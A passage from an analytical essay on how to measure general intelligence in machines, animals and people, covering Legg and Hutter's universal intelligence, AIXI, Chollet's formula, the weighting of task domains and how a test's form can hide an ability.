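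Suppose AIXI gives the trap a probability of about 99% and the ordinary mixture about 1%, and total reward runs from 0 to 1. Departing from the policy of doing nothing earns 0 if the trap is real and at most 1 if it is not, so its expected value is at most about 0.01. AIXI therefore does nothing unless the expected reward from doing nothing falls below that very low level. While it does nothing, it cannot find out whether the trap is real, because the trap looks just like the ordinary mixture until AIXI departs from the policy.

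This problem arises because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. It does not affect systems that only make predictions. A program that predicts the next number in a sequence sees the right answer whatever it guessed, so a bad prior causes only a limited number of mistakes.

If we give AIXI a dogmatic prior built on a terrible policy and score it using an ordinary reference machine, its score can come as close as we like to the lowest possible. We can also leave AIXI unchanged and lower its score by changing the reference machine used in the measure. AIXI's first action is fixed, so we choose a reference machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores almost 0, while any agent that starts with a different action scores almost 1. For any computable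 policy, including doing nothing, there is also a reference machine that brings its score as close as we like to the highest possible.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". At the least, universal intelligence has no meaning until somebody picks a reference machine, which means deciding which environments matter most. Every such measure therefore reflects a judgement about what matters, as a test battery does. Some choices may still be more natural than others. The machines in these proofs exist only to produce absurd rankings, and Leike and Hutter themselves say we should regard them as unnatural.

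Legg and Veness also mention a partial remedy, letting agents practise on sample environments before the test. They expect that with such practice, very powerful agents such as AIXI would score highly on any reference machine. Practice would presumably defeat the rigged measure, because AIXI would find that its usual first action led to disaster in nearly every sample. It might not help an AIXI that already had a dogmatic prior, since that agent would avoid experimenting during practice too.

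### Looking for a natural machine

Most of this problem would disappear if one reference machine were clearly the natural choice. Legg and Hutter suggested allowing only very simple machines, with few internal states and symbols. This rules out a machine with a built-in dictionary but still leaves many candidates.

Markus Müller tried to find the most natural machines by comparing them only with each other. He considered a process that moves at random from one machine to another, where a move is more likely when the translation program between the two is short. If the time spent on each machine settled into stable proportions, those proportions would measure how natural each machine is. Müller proved that no stable proportions exist. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, and in 2015 they saw no answer in sight.

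Another idea is to accept only machines that need short translators to and from some standard machine. Somebody would have to choose the standard, though, and the rule might still admit some bad machines. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a dogmatic machine that holds AIXI to a given policy whenever that policy is worth more than 0.01 needs at most 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to include the policy, so it is long for an elaborate policy but short for a simple one such as "do nothing".

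Legg and Veness also raise the possibility of making the machine resemble the real world, with three-dimensional space and basic physics. Each environment's weight would then roughly match how often it occurs in the real world. This gives up the ideal of a measure with no viewpoint, but people, animals and the controller share this viewpoint, since they all have to operate in the same universe. However, such a machine is much harder to build, and its designers would have to decide which parts of the world to include.

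Until somebody finds a better answer, a tester can at least check whether the ranking holds across several reasonable machines. An agent that came first on all of them would have a much stronger claim to generality than P in the toy case.

### The anytime test

To turn the definition into a test, a tester has to replace the infinite sums and the uncomputable K with quantities that can be computed. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) aims for an "anytime test" that works for any system, living or artificial, whatever its speed or level of intelligence. The tester should be able to stop at any moment and still have an estimate, which would become more accurate the longer the test ran.

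They found that sampling environments by Legg and Hutter's weights would not work well. By their estimate, the 16 or so simplest environments would have about 95% of the total weight, leaving little for more interesting ones. A genius who was careless with trivial tasks would get a bad score. The controller's skill with a power grid would hardly count, because any program that simulates a power grid is long.

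Many environments also reveal nothing about the agent, such as those that give the same reward whatever it does. So Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require that an agent can always still affect how much reward it gets, even after a serious mistake that is permanent, as mistakes often are in life. Ordinary draughts fails this requirement because a player can reach a position where every move loses. It would pass if players scored more for holding out longer.

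The traps in Leike and Hutter's proofs are also dead ends, so this rule would exclude them. It would not prevent all rigging, since a trap could give tiny rewards that varied slightly with the agent's actions.

Two further changes make the scores easier to interpret and to compute. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and each environment is balanced so that an agent acting at random has an expected total reward of zero. The test also replaces K with the length of a program plus the logarithm of the longest time it takes to respond. This measure can be computed once the number of rounds is limited, and it excludes environments that would leave the agent waiting for years.

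Finally, the test adapts to whoever is taking it. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis supervised by Hernández-Orallo, illustrates why with mazes. If a test starts with an almost empty maze and adds one wall at a time, it will soon reach the right level for a donkey, but a person will first have to solve many mazes that are too easy. An adaptive test moves to harder tasks sooner if the early ones go well. Its early estimates vary widely, so stopping very soon gives an unreliable score.

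### Sampling random worlds

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. They estimated universal intelligence by generating random programs, treating each one as an environment, and averaging the rewards an agent earned. They called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

The test's reference machine uses BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, plus a ninth that produces random values. The test writes each program by choosing symbols at random until the program is complete. Longer programs come up less often, in the proportion the formula requires, so the test doesn't need to calculate K or apply the weights separately. It discards programs that ignore the agent's actions, produce no output, or take more than 1,000 steps to respond. About 90% of programs respond within that limit.

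Each remaining program runs twice, the second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero. The agent plays a fixed number of rounds in each run, and its AIQ is its average reward over thousands of programs.

Legg and Veness tested a random agent, an agent that tracks only the average reward of each action, three versions of a simple learning method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. Most were tested on 10,000 sampled programs, but MC-AIXI was too slow for that many. With 100,000 rounds per program, the agents ranked in the order the researchers expected, with the random agent last and MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials MC-AIXI did comparatively worse because it learns slowly, but the others kept their order. Small changes to the reference machine, such as using 2, 10 or 20 values instead of 5, made no real difference.

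This is encouraging but limited evidence. The agents all learned from rewards, and the researchers already had a good idea of how they should rank. The variations were all small changes to one machine, and Legg and Veness describe their result as a single data point. Still, it suggests that a tester who picks a convenient simple machine will not get the absurd rankings in Leike and Hutter's proofs.

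Trivial environments also dominated the sample less than Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had feared. Programs of up to 10 symbols made up just under 40% of it. Legg and Veness found the programs with fewer than 5 symbols dull and many of those with around 30 incomprehensible. If a test's designers cannot understand its tasks, those tasks probably contain little human bias. But it is hard to say how success at them relates to anything an agent might do outside the test.

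### People against Q-learning

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified prototype of the anytime test to people and to Q-learning. Q-learning keeps a table estimating how good each action is in each situation and adjusts the estimates after every reward. The researchers chose it because it was a standard method, though they did not consider it very intelligent.

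Each test had seven exercises, in which the player moved around a network of three to nine cells, which people saw as coloured squares on a screen. Two other symbols, Good and Evil, moved around the same cells in a repeating pattern. Sharing a cell with Good earned a positive reward and sharing one with Evil earned a negative reward, but nobody told the players this. Each exercise lasted 20 to 80 moves. The whole test had 350 moves, and the researchers expected a person to finish it in about 20 minutes.

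The participants were 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department. Each took a different randomly generated test, and Q-learning took all 20. On a scale where random play averages 0 and the maximum is 1, people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant, and there was no clear difference at any network size. Both people and Q-learning scored lower when patterns were more complex, but the relationship between complexity and scores was stronger for Q-learning.

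Neither the people nor Q-learning did especially well. In a separate run on one eight-cell network, Insa Cabrera found that an agent following a fixed rule, to go to Good when it could and otherwise avoid Evil, averaged nearly 0.5. Most of the people said afterwards that they had not understood how the exercises worked until about halfway through, and the colours had distracted them. Q-learning had an advantage because the researchers had tried 400 combinations of its settings in advance, each over 1,000 practice sessions, and kept the best.

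Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took the tie between people and Q-learning as evidence against the test. They reasoned that people are far more intelligent than Q-learning, so a test that cannot separate the two does not put them on a common scale. With a pass mark of 0.25, Q-learning would have passed and the average person would have failed.

This reasoning is a little awkward for a test that was not supposed to be modelled on humans. Insa Cabrera writes that the researchers assumed human superiority without testing it, so people were the standard after all. Legg and Hutter had already considered that people might not score much higher than some algorithms, and someone could accept the result on that basis.

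But another of Insa Cabrera's experiments gives a reason to doubt that Q-learning is general, without comparing it with people. He added several other agents to the network. They took none of Q-learning's rewards, so the task was no harder, yet Q-learning's scores fell. Its table treats every new arrangement of the agents as a new situation, so it has to learn what to do in each one separately. A learner that irrelevant details confuse so easily is not very general by any of the definitions in use.

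Insa-Cabrera and colleagues mainly blame the weighting towards simple environments, which produces short random patterns and almost never lets an agent build on earlier knowledge or interact with other agents. Legg and Veness suspected that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. They also thought the prototype had moved far from universal intelligence, because it generated small networks instead of sampling programs from a general-purpose machine. The trial included only 20 people and made many simplifications, so it is stronger evidence against the prototype than against the idea behind it.

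Insa Cabrera's proposed remedy was to give more weight to environments that call for social skills and accumulated knowledge. These abilities are useful, but Insa Cabrera chose them by asking what made humans so successful. People would probably score well above Q-learning on a test revised this way. The test would also be harder for the controller, which has never had to interact with other agents.

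### A program that passes IQ tests

Human-centred tests can also overrate simple programs. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a program that could pass IQ tests. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues cite it as proof that a relatively simple program can score well on them. Legg and Hutter grant that such a program might earn a respectable IQ, but say it would be almost useless for anything else.

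IQ tests can use a few kinds of question to stand in for a much wider range because people's abilities are correlated. Legg and Hutter point out that this assumes the test-taker is not just a collection of routines for common IQ questions. The assumption is safe for a human or an ape but not for a computer. The program's score is a false pass, even though the test works well on the population it was designed for.

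Basing the questions on mathematics instead of psychology does not solve this by itself. Before the anytime test, Hernández-Orallo helped develop the C-test, which asks for the next letter in a series such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). It grades each series by a computable variant of Kolmogorov complexity, and people's scores on it correlated strongly with their IQ scores. But according to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, the 2003 program showed that the C-test could not be a universal test either, because a specialised program can learn to continue a series whether a psychologist or a formula produced it. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) also reject chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as measures of machine intelligence, because both are complex but specific.

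A wide sample of unfamiliar environments gives much better protection against false passes, because a program written for a few types of question would score poorly in the rest. Even so, Leike and Hutter show that a lookup table could come close to the top score for universal intelligence. If later rewards count for little, the table would only need to list what AIXI would do in every situation that could arise in a limited number of early rounds. Like Block's look-up tree, it would be impossible to build. Block would have called it a false pass, but Legg and Hutter would not, because they hold that only performance across a wide range of environments matters, not the mechanism that produces it.

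## Which tasks should count towards generality

Legg and Hutter's phrase "a wide range of environments" doesn't specify which environments to include or how much each should count, so every tester has to choose. Hendrycks and colleagues gave ten human abilities 10% each. Legg and Veness sampled random programs, but on a reference machine they had picked. Leaving a task out gives it a weight of zero. A score therefore depends on the tester's weights as well as on the system, and the weights can determine whether a system unlike a person passes.

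### Forty domains, two verdicts

Suppose researchers agree on a list of 40 task domains. People are strong in ten, such as conversation and recognising everyday objects, and weak in the other thirty, such as finding patterns in thousands of simultaneous sensor readings or fitting shapes together in five dimensions. A typical adult scores 1.0 in each of the ten and 0.2 in each of the thirty. An imaginary system, X, scores 0.30 and 0.95 respectively.

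| Domains that count equally | X | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| The ten human-strong domains only | 30% | 100% |
| All 40 domains | 79% | 40% |
| 70 domains, after splitting each of the ten into four | 58% | 66% |

Over all 40 domains, X averages (10 × 0.30 + 30 × 0.95) / 40, or about 0.79. With a pass mark of 70%, X would pass the full test and fail the human one, while the adult would do the opposite. If the human-strong domains carry a share w of the total weight, X scores 0.95 − 0.65w and the adult scores 0.2 + 0.8w, so X scores higher whenever w is below about 0.52.

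The last row of the table shows that the verdict can change even if nobody means to favour people. If the researchers divide conversation into storytelling, small talk, argument and jokes, and split each of the other nine human-strong domains into four as well, the list grows to 70 domains, 40 of which suit people. The adult now leads X, though neither has changed. Researchers probably draw finer distinctions among human abilities than among unfamiliar ones because they know human abilities better.

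Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that general intelligence cannot be reduced to one number without arbitrary choices. They say a tester can divide tasks into types, weight the types and add a penalty for serious incompetence, but someone else could always build a scoring system that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also conclude that there is no sharp break between narrow and general systems.

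Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that the ranking of X and the adult depends on the weights, because the two have opposite strengths. But if one system beats another in every domain, every weighting puts them in the same order. Some other rankings are also much less sensitive to the weights. A chess program that scored 1.0 in one of the thirty domains and zero everywhere else would overtake the adult only if that domain carried about a third of the total weight, with the other 39 sharing the rest equally. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard. A tester can therefore report how much the weights would have to change to reverse a ranking, which is more informative than a single total.

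### Who chose the other thirty

X's 79% is impressive only if the thirty domains are really different from one another. X's makers could list thirty kinds of arithmetic, such as long division and calculating the digits of pi, and a pocket calculator might do well in all of them. Correlations between people's scores would not show whether the domains overlap for X, because X may solve the tasks differently from people. It would help if people who had never seen X chose the domains and had to explain why anyone would want each task done.

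Human testers can also unintentionally choose tasks that favour humans. According to Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World*, the tasks that researchers use to assess animals' intelligence tend to suit human strengths.

Even success in 30 very different domains would not show that X is a general learner. X might be a single system that worked out all 30 for itself, or it might be 30 specialist programs that engineers wrote separately and put behind one interface. Both would have the same scores on the 40 domains, but only the general learner would be likely to cope with a 41st that nobody had planned for.

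The same doubt arises with animals. California ground squirrels chew shed rattlesnake skin and rub it on their bodies to disguise their scent. Desmond and Haslam point out in *What is intelligent life?* that the same squirrels freeze in front of oncoming cars. Freezing is a fixed response that usually works against predators, which are sensitive to movement. The snakeskin trick looks cunning, but an observer who saw only that couldn't tell how the squirrel would handle a new kind of danger.

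In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that high skill is poor evidence of general intelligence in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could presumably have learned many other things. A machine's developers can instead give it the skill by building in knowledge of the game or supplying enormous amounts of training data. Chollet's example is a table that stores past situations with a good action for each, and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, but it would be no better prepared for anything else.

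OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 was a less extreme case. After training for the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, it beat top human players in matches limited to some of the game's characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

X can still be general if it is made of separate parts. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that some AI models already send each query to a specialised part of the network. But X must be able to produce a new specialist when it meets a new task. If engineers have to write one each time, the generality belongs to the engineers. Chollet likewise separates the program that performs a task from the system that generated the program, and credits only the generating system with intelligence.

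To find out whether X is a general learner or a bundle, a tester could keep some domains secret from X's makers and then let X practise in them. A general learner should improve with practice, while a bundle should stay at about the same level. The controller would probably do well on this test as long as the new tasks reached it as streams of numbers.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem implies

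A measure of generality has to favour some tasks over others, because any two optimisation methods perform equally well when their results are averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. This result is the No Free Lunch theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues credit to a 1997 paper by Wolpert and Macready.

For example, three closed boxes might each contain either a coin or nothing, which gives eight possible arrangements. A searcher opens one box at a time until a coin turns up. Searching from left to right finds a coin on the first look in four arrangements, on the second in two and on the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no coin. Any other order gives the same numbers, however clever the reasoning behind it.

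If whoever fills the boxes nearly always puts a coin in the rightmost one and rarely puts one anywhere else, checking them from right to left is much faster. A method can outperform the others only by suiting the problems it is used on.

A test that weighted all possible problems equally would therefore give X, the adult and a blind search the same score. To distinguish between them, a test has to favour some problems over others, but the theorem gives no reason to favour the ones that people are good at.

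The theorem also doesn't show that general intelligence is impossible. Chollet points out that it assumes all problems are equally likely, whereas the problems that matter in our universe are a special selection shaped by its physical laws. Most of the problems in the theorem's average are like boxes filled by tossing a coin. They contain no pattern that a learner could use, and nobody needs a system that is good at them.

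Goldfeder and colleagues apply the theorem too broadly. They use it to reject as infeasible any definition of AGI that covers all computable tasks, and they reject Legg and Hutter's definition because nothing with finite resources could perform strongly in so many environments. But Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, so their average differs from the one in the theorem. Agents can score very differently on Legg and Hutter's measure, and an agent can score highly without performing strongly in every environment.

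The argument about resources does not really depend on the theorem. Goldfeder and colleagues reason that a system with finite energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, would have almost none to spend on each. That would be decisive if every task needed its own share, but many tasks overlap. Someone who has learned to add, for example, does not have to learn every sum separately. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure and do harm when they compete for the same capacity. How well one system can cover thirty domains depends on how much those domains have in common, which researchers would have to find out by experiment.

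### Chollet's case for human tasks

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task adds the following to a system's score, and the total is the average over all the tasks in a chosen scope:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Value is how much we care about the task, and skill is the level the system has to reach. Priors are the fraction of the whole solution that the system has before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and is high when neither the system's starting knowledge nor the simplest behaviour that worked in training supplies much of what the test requires.

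The last part of the formula in "On the Measure of Intelligence" divides a task's generalisation difficulty by the sum of a system's priors and experience. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task, and both have a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.1. If the first needs experience of 0.2, this part of the formula comes to 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. If the second needs experience of 0.5, it comes to 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. By this measure, the first system is twice as intelligent on the task, although both would get the same score on a test of final skill.

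The formula rightly gives little credit to bundles of specialists. If engineers have built in a complete solution to a task, the system's priors are close to 1 and the generalisation difficulty is close to 0, so the task adds almost nothing to the system's score however well it performs. However, Chollet's quantities, like Legg and Hutter's, depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly.

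The weights in the 40-domain example correspond to "value" in Chollet's formula, which he acknowledges is subjective. Setting the value of the thirty domains to zero would remove them from X's score. If all 40 domains had the same value and X learned quickly in the thirty, X could score well above the adult. The formula allows either choice, so using human tasks needs a separate justification.

Chollet begins that argument by comparing intelligence with physical fitness. If we tested people on running, swimming, sit-ups and throwing a basketball, their results would probably all be correlated, and we could extract a general factor of fitness. This would not make the human body general in any absolute sense, since it cannot survive on Venus or in most of the ocean. Human thinking is limited in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but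 at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They can pack flat shapes well and solid ones less well, and can hardly work in four dimensions at all.

Chollet argues that if human intelligence is limited in scope, then a measure of intelligence always needs a stated scope. He allows that a very different intelligence could exist and be valuable, but he thinks tasks relevant to people are the only scope anyone can meaningfully assess at present. He also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all agents.

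This is a good argument for testing tasks that matter to people, but those are not always the tasks that people do well. Keeping a power grid stable and predicting the shapes of proteins both matter a great deal to people, but nobody can do either reliably by eye. Suppose that twelve of the thirty domains are like this. Over those twelve and the ten human-strong domains, X scores 65% and the adult 56%. X can therefore outscore the adult even on a test that includes only tasks that matter to people.

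Chollet would be wary of this comparison. He recommends comparing two systems only on tasks that both can learn to the same level, because the speed of learning means little if they end up at very different levels. If that level is 0.5, and the scores in the example are the best that X and the adult can reach, there is no domain where both reach it. The two then can't be compared under his rule, which is at least better than declaring that X has failed.

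He also warns against using lists of human abilities as a strict template for testing AI. He writes that psychologists still disagree about these lists, which may also be too human-centred, so the lists should serve at best as inspiration. He would leave out acquired abilities such as reading and writing, since a system that learns efficiently should be able to pick them up. Hendrycks and colleagues do nearly the opposite, giving 30% of their total score to general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics combined.

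Chollet's own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), avoids language and school knowledge. A test-taker sees about three examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. But ARC assumes some knowledge that Chollet takes to be innate in people, including that objects persist, agents have goals, and shapes have an inside and an outside. He says that a system without this knowledge is at a disadvantage. The controller would be such a system, because it has never had to deal with an object.

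Another argument for using human tasks, which Goldfeder and colleagues attribute to Hendrycks and his co-authors, is that people are the only known example of general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel question this premise, since apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling. Even if the premise is true, a single example can't show which of its features are essential. French's islanders had the same problem in defining flight, because seagulls were the only flying animals they knew. Human performance is a useful check that a test isn't impossible, but that doesn't mean every general system must have the full range of human abilities.

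### The dispute over chess

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that people are not general at all. In a conversation in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that AGI really means human-level AI and that the term rests on a hidden assumption that human intelligence is general. If it were, he says, a $30 gadget could not beat you at chess. Goldfeder and colleagues, whose paper LeCun co-authored, make much the same argument about Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best human player ever. They say he is good at chess only by human standards, and that writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard.

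The chess gadget shows that people are not the best at everything, but it can only play chess. Generality is about how many kinds of task a system can handle, so losing to a specialist at one task is not evidence against human generality. The point about standards is stronger, because a tester who sets full marks at the level of the best human will give that person 100% even if the performance is poor by any other measure.

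When Yann LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast in December 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that LeCun was confusing it with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Hassabis agreed that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

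Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, it can in practice handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They say we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots.

Neither standard helps a tester. An ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and could run a brilliant learning program if somebody wrote one, so generality in that sense does little to separate a person from a laptop. X would presumably qualify too, whatever it scored in conversation. Any finite system, including whatever Goldfeder and colleagues hope to build, can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. A more useful standard, between these two, is how wide a range of real tasks a system can learn with the time and memory it actually has.

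Hassabis argues more convincingly from what people have done within those limits. Human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. Evolution could not have prepared anyone specifically to design an airliner, so these inventions are evidence that people are general learners. They do not show that every general learner must have the same range of abilities as a person.

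程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, reports Hassabis's view that true AGI needs the full cognitive range of the human brain and must be capable of original thought. In February 2026 he proposed testing originality by giving an AI only the scientific knowledge that people had before 1901 and seeing whether it can derive what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Passing would be remarkable, but almost every human would fail, and so would X if it cannot follow a scientific paper.

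Other researchers distinguish general intelligence from human-level intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote Goertzel's view that AGI is an abstract idea with no essential tie to any human characteristic. They also report his explanation that researchers focus on the human level because it is a more concrete target. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Pei Wang's objection that a human-centred definition excludes an endless variety of non-human intelligence.

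Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with a new goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would qualify if it could adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they cannot. They would measure how quickly it learns new tasks. Testers would not need a fixed checklist of skills, and a non-human system's strengths at tasks people cannot do could count.

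Yet this standard is harder for an unfamiliar mind to meet than most definitions of AGI. X would have to become better than people in all ten human-strong domains, and a system that could never learn to hold a conversation would fail however well it did elsewhere. The abstract has a looser version, which covers only the important things that people can do. Either way, somebody has to decide which tasks are useful or important, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined, although its meaning now determines how much each task counts, as the weights did. Learning speed alone can also mislead, since a system that starts with most of the answer will seem to learn it quickly. Chollet's formula corrects for this by accounting for priors.

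### Whether intelligence is only a human label

The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam go further than any of these critics. They argue that intelligence is a label people attach to a mix of separate traits that helped our ancestors survive, such as planning, tool use and communication. They compare it to a rainbow, which is real but visible only from the right place. In their view, we notice intelligence when someone solves a problem in a way we did not expect, and we stop calling the behaviour intelligent once we can predict it. They conclude that the search for AGI is misguided, because intelligence makes no sense apart from human perceptions.

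This explains a lot about how people use the word, and why they might wrongly expect a sea otter that uses tools to also be able to count.

But one of Desmond and Haslam's own examples shows the limits of the idea. *Portia* spiders can plan a complicated route to their prey and follow it even after losing sight of the prey. This discovery surprised people, but, as Desmond and Haslam say, it did not change what the spiders had been doing all along. Similarly, whether X can learn a new task does not depend on what people expect. A test can therefore be wrong about X's abilities even if people invented the label. Desmond and Haslam also worry that we will miss ways of succeeding, in animals or machines, that are too alien for our concepts.

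If testers dropped the word "intelligence", they would still have to choose tasks, but they might have to say what the test is for. An employer who wants a receptionist could reasonably put 80% of the weight on the human-strong domains, in which case X would score 43% overall and the adult 84%. A regulator deciding how closely to supervise X might put 80% on the other thirty domains, because people would find it hardest to keep up there. X would then score 82% and the adult 36%.

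## How the form of a test can hide an ability

A tester who has chosen the right abilities still needs tasks that reveal them, and every task also requires abilities other than the one being tested. An examiner might give the controller a written exam to find out whether it can run a chemical reactor. The controller can run one, but it would score zero because it cannot read the questions.

Reading is an auxiliary demand here, meaning something the test requires besides the ability in question. Other auxiliary demands include having a particular sense or body part, being able to answer in a particular way, and wanting the prize enough to try. Test designers easily overlook demands they can meet without effort.

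### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, what a test-taker does on the day, from competence, what the test-taker is able to do. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define both terms to fit machines too. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the subject but perform badly because of panic in the exam.

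Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply this distinction to language models in only one direction. They say researchers ask whether a model that does well really has the ability, but seldom ask whether something other than a lack of ability made a model do badly.

The effects of auxiliary demands, the skills a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure, compound quickly. A test-taker with the ability may also have to understand the instructions, make out a picture and answer in the right format. If it manages each of these 90% of the time, independently of the others, it passes about 73% of the time. At 50% each, it passes only 12.5% of the time. Failure in that case is very weak evidence that the ability is missing, since the test-taker would probably have failed even with it.

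### Elephants, mirrors and sticks

Animal research has examples of tests that probably missed an ability, because researchers sometimes repeat a failed test in another form. In the mirror test for self-recognition, a researcher marks an animal's body where the animal can see the mark only in a mirror. If the animal looks in the mirror and then touches the mark on itself, it has presumably recognised the reflection as its own.

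Daniel Povinelli reported in 1989 that two Asian elephants had failed the mirror self-recognition test, although they could use a mirror to find hidden food. The mirror was fairly small and out of their reach. In 2006, Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss tried again at the Bronx Zoo with a mirror about two and a half metres square, which the elephants could approach, touch and look behind. One of the three elephants, Happy, passed the test when she repeatedly used her trunk to touch a white cross on her head.

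Happy's pass is good evidence that an elephant can recognise itself, but it doesn't prove that the small mirror caused the earlier failures. Povinelli tested different elephants, which might have failed with a large mirror too, as two of the three at the Bronx Zoo did. Those two may have recognised themselves but not cared about the mark. Elephants cover themselves in mud and dust, so a little paint gives them no obvious reason to investigate. Millière and Rathkopf likewise note that an animal may fail the mirror test because it lacks the motivation to remove a mark.

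Preston Foerder and colleagues (2011) tested one elephant, a seven-year-old male named Kandula, on several versions of a problem. They hung food out of his reach and left sticks nearby. Chimpanzees have solved such problems by reaching with a stick, but Kandula did not. When he had a large plastic cube, he moved it under the food and stood on it to reach the food. He later fetched the cube from other places, used other objects when it was missing, and tried stacking smaller ones.

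Foerder and colleagues suggest that the stick was the problem. An elephant uses its trunk to smell and feel for food as well as to grip, and it can't do this nearly as well with its trunk wrapped around a stick. The version with sticks was therefore a suitable test of problem-solving only for animals that can hold a tool without giving up an important sense. A researcher who ran only that version could have concluded that elephants lack insight.

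### The chimpanzee that beat the students

The form of a test can also exaggerate a non-human's ability relative to people's. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2007) flashed five numerals on a touchscreen for about a fifth of a second, then covered them with white squares that the player had to touch in the order of the hidden numerals. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu was right about 80% of the time, while university students managed about 40%.

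Unlike the students, Ayumu had practised extensively. When Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people similar practice in 2009, both became as accurate as Ayumu. A year later, Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two students clearly outperformed him after training. Ayumu's memory is still impressive, but the evidence that it is better than a person's largely disappeared once people had practised too.

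Researchers have underestimated language models by preparing them less for a test than they prepared people. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no such preparation. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been tested on.

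### Two ways to underrate a language model

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for a researcher's assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence. In one of their examples, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank used two methods to test whether language models are sensitive to grammar. They showed a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which was the better sentence. They also checked, without asking, which sentence the model treated as more probable. Models often did better on the second test. Answering a question about grammar takes a different skill from following grammar, just as many people speak correctly but couldn't explain a rule.

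A tester can also hide an ability by limiting how much computation a model may do. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model called Huginn, which can repeat its internal processing a chosen number of times before it answers. It had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big to fit. The model favoured "jars" after only a few repetitions, but favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Since the model and the question stayed the same, the mistake came from the limit on computation.

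The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, mechanistic chauvinism, affects how researchers judge systems that pass. A researcher sees that a model reaches the right answers by a method people don't use and concludes that it lacks real competence. In their example, a model might learn a general procedure for addition that differs from the human one, and it would be odd to deny that it can add. A model that had only memorised a table of sums would lack that general ability, because it could not handle a sum outside the table. Unlike Legg and Hutter, Millière and Rathkopf care about mechanism, but only because it affects how far the ability extends.

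### Excusing every failure

A sympathetic tester could blame any failure on auxiliary demands. For example, someone could claim that a chess program, which cannot hold a conversation, has the competence to do so and merely lacks a vocabulary. The definition of competence allows this because it refers to ideal conditions without specifying them, so they could be stretched to include changing the program itself. Millière and Rathkopf warn against replacing one bias with its opposite, crediting models with human qualities on too little evidence.

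Blaming a failure on an extra demand in the test deserves to be taken seriously if we can check whether that demand was the cause. Removing it should raise the score, and the tester must be able to remove it without supplying the ability itself. Giving Kandula the cube meets both conditions, because nobody showed him what to do with it, while giving the chess program a phrasebook would meet neither.

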